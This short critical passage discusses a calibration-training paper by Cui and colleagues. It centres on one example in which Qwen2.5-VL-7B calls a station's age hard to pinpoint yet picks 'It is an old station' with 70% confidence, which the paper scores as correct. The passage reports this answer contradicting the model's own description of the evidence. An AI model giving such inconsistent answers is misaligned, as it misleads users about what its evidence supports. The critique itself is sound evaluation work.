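One of the paper's examples of success is close to an uncertainty hallucination. The model had to choose what could be inferred about a train station's age from four options, none of which was "can't tell". Before the new training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered with 90% confidence that the station dated from the last decade. Afterwards it described the train as modern and the station's age as hard to pinpoint, then chose "It is an old station" with 70% confidence. Cui and colleagues count this as correct and better calibrated, although the answer contradicts the model's description of the evidence.
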